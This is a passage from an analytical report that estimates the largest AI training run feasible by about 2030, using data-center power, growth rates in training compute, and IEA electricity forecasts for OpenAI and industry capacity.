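Epoch AI's conversion from power to computation has held up well. A campus with 5 gigawatts of facility power and a PUE of 1.3 has about 3.8 gigawatts for its hardware. With chips as efficient as Hyperion's, a 300-day run at 40 percent utilization would total 2.0 × 10^29 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI projected in 2024. The forecast looks high now because no company has a firm plan for a campus of that size by 2030 and a run is unlikely to last 300 days.

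Projections based only on the trend are further from the central estimate. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. A thousand times Grok 4's compute is about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which is about nine times the central estimate and above the high estimate.

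### What a discount costs in months

If training compute is growing quickly, a large discount delays a given run size by less than it might seem. When compute grows by a factor of g each year, dividing it by k delays any given run size by

months of delay = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If g is 4.5, halving capacity costs about five and a half months. Epoch AI puts past growth for frontier language models at about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from four to six, which would make the cost of halving between 4.6 and 6 months.

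The table also gives two slower growth rates. The computing capacity of the largest site has recently grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Training compute would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year to get from Grok 4 to the central estimate by the end of 2030.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Half the compute | 3.5 times less | 10 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 5.5 months | 10 months | 18 months |
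| 3.3 times | 7 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 2.4 times | 9.5 months | 17 months | 32 months |

The central estimate falls short of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by a factor of 3.5. A run of that size would come in late 2031 at the fastest growth rate, 4.5 times a year, and in mid-2032 at the slowest. The slowest rate fits the estimate better, because it is inconsistent to discount the announcements heavily and then assume that growth continues at 4.5 times a year.

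The last column shows the whole discount, from all 36 gigawatts to the 3.6 available to one run, in years of growth. It equals a year and a half if growth stays fast and more than two and a half years if it doesn't.

Disagreements about cancellation and delay matter less. The low and high estimates for OpenAI's known sites, 5.1 and 10.5 gigawatts, differ by about a factor of two, which is about six months of growth at 4.5-fold a year.

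### Does this fit the IEA's forecast?

The IEA's forecast for electricity use is a check on the total. Its November projection is that all data centers will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year in 2030, under a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, the draw would be about 114 gigawatts.

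This figure can't be compared directly with announced gigawatts, because an announcement gives a maximum and the IEA's projection gives actual use. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the IEA also expects 120 gigawatts of new data center capacity by the end of the decade. Consumption was 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the projected increase to 1,000 terawatt-hours equals an average of 59 gigawatts. If both figures cover the same years, the new capacity would run at about half its maximum on average.

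That is low but plausible. The IEA notes that operators fill data centers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they initially need. Experts told Epoch AI in 2024 that data centers used about 40 to 50 percent of their rated capacity on average, while the Virginia utility Dominion reported 60 percent. A forecaster who treated the 114 gigawatts as a limit on capacity would therefore rule out far too many announced projects.

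According to O'Sullivan, more than three-quarters of the 120 gigawatts, or more than 90 gigawatts, will power servers designed for AI. In the central case, OpenAI adds about 10 gigawatts of IT power, or 13 gigawatts of facility power at a PUE of 1.3. If the IEA counts facility power, that is about 15 percent of the new AI capacity. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the central case fits the IEA's total with little or no gain in OpenAI's share. In the high case, OpenAI would need about 30 percent of the new capacity.

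The original 36 gigawatts would be 40 percent of the new AI capacity if that figure is for facility power, and about half if it is for IT power. Morgan Stanley's 16 gigawatts for SpaceX by 2030 would take roughly another fifth. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and every company in China would have to share the rest. Either the IEA's total is much too low or companies won't build everything they have announced by 2030.

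The IEA's figures also help to check the allowance for unannounced sites. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an IEA count of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, which O'Sullivan describes as under construction. That leaves about 40 of the 90 gigawatts, or 44 percent, for smaller sites, sites already open and sites where work hasn't begun. In the central case, unannounced sites supply 4 gigawatts, or 40 percent, of OpenAI's new capacity. That share is close to the most the IEA's figures allow, unless many of the 93 sites open after 2030, so the allowance may be slightly generous.

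The central run's hardware would draw 3.6 gigawatts, or about 4.7 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. That is 4 percent of the average power draw of all the world's data centers in 2030. A 120-day run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP on chips like Hyperion's would need about 12.5 gigawatts, or 11 percent of that average.
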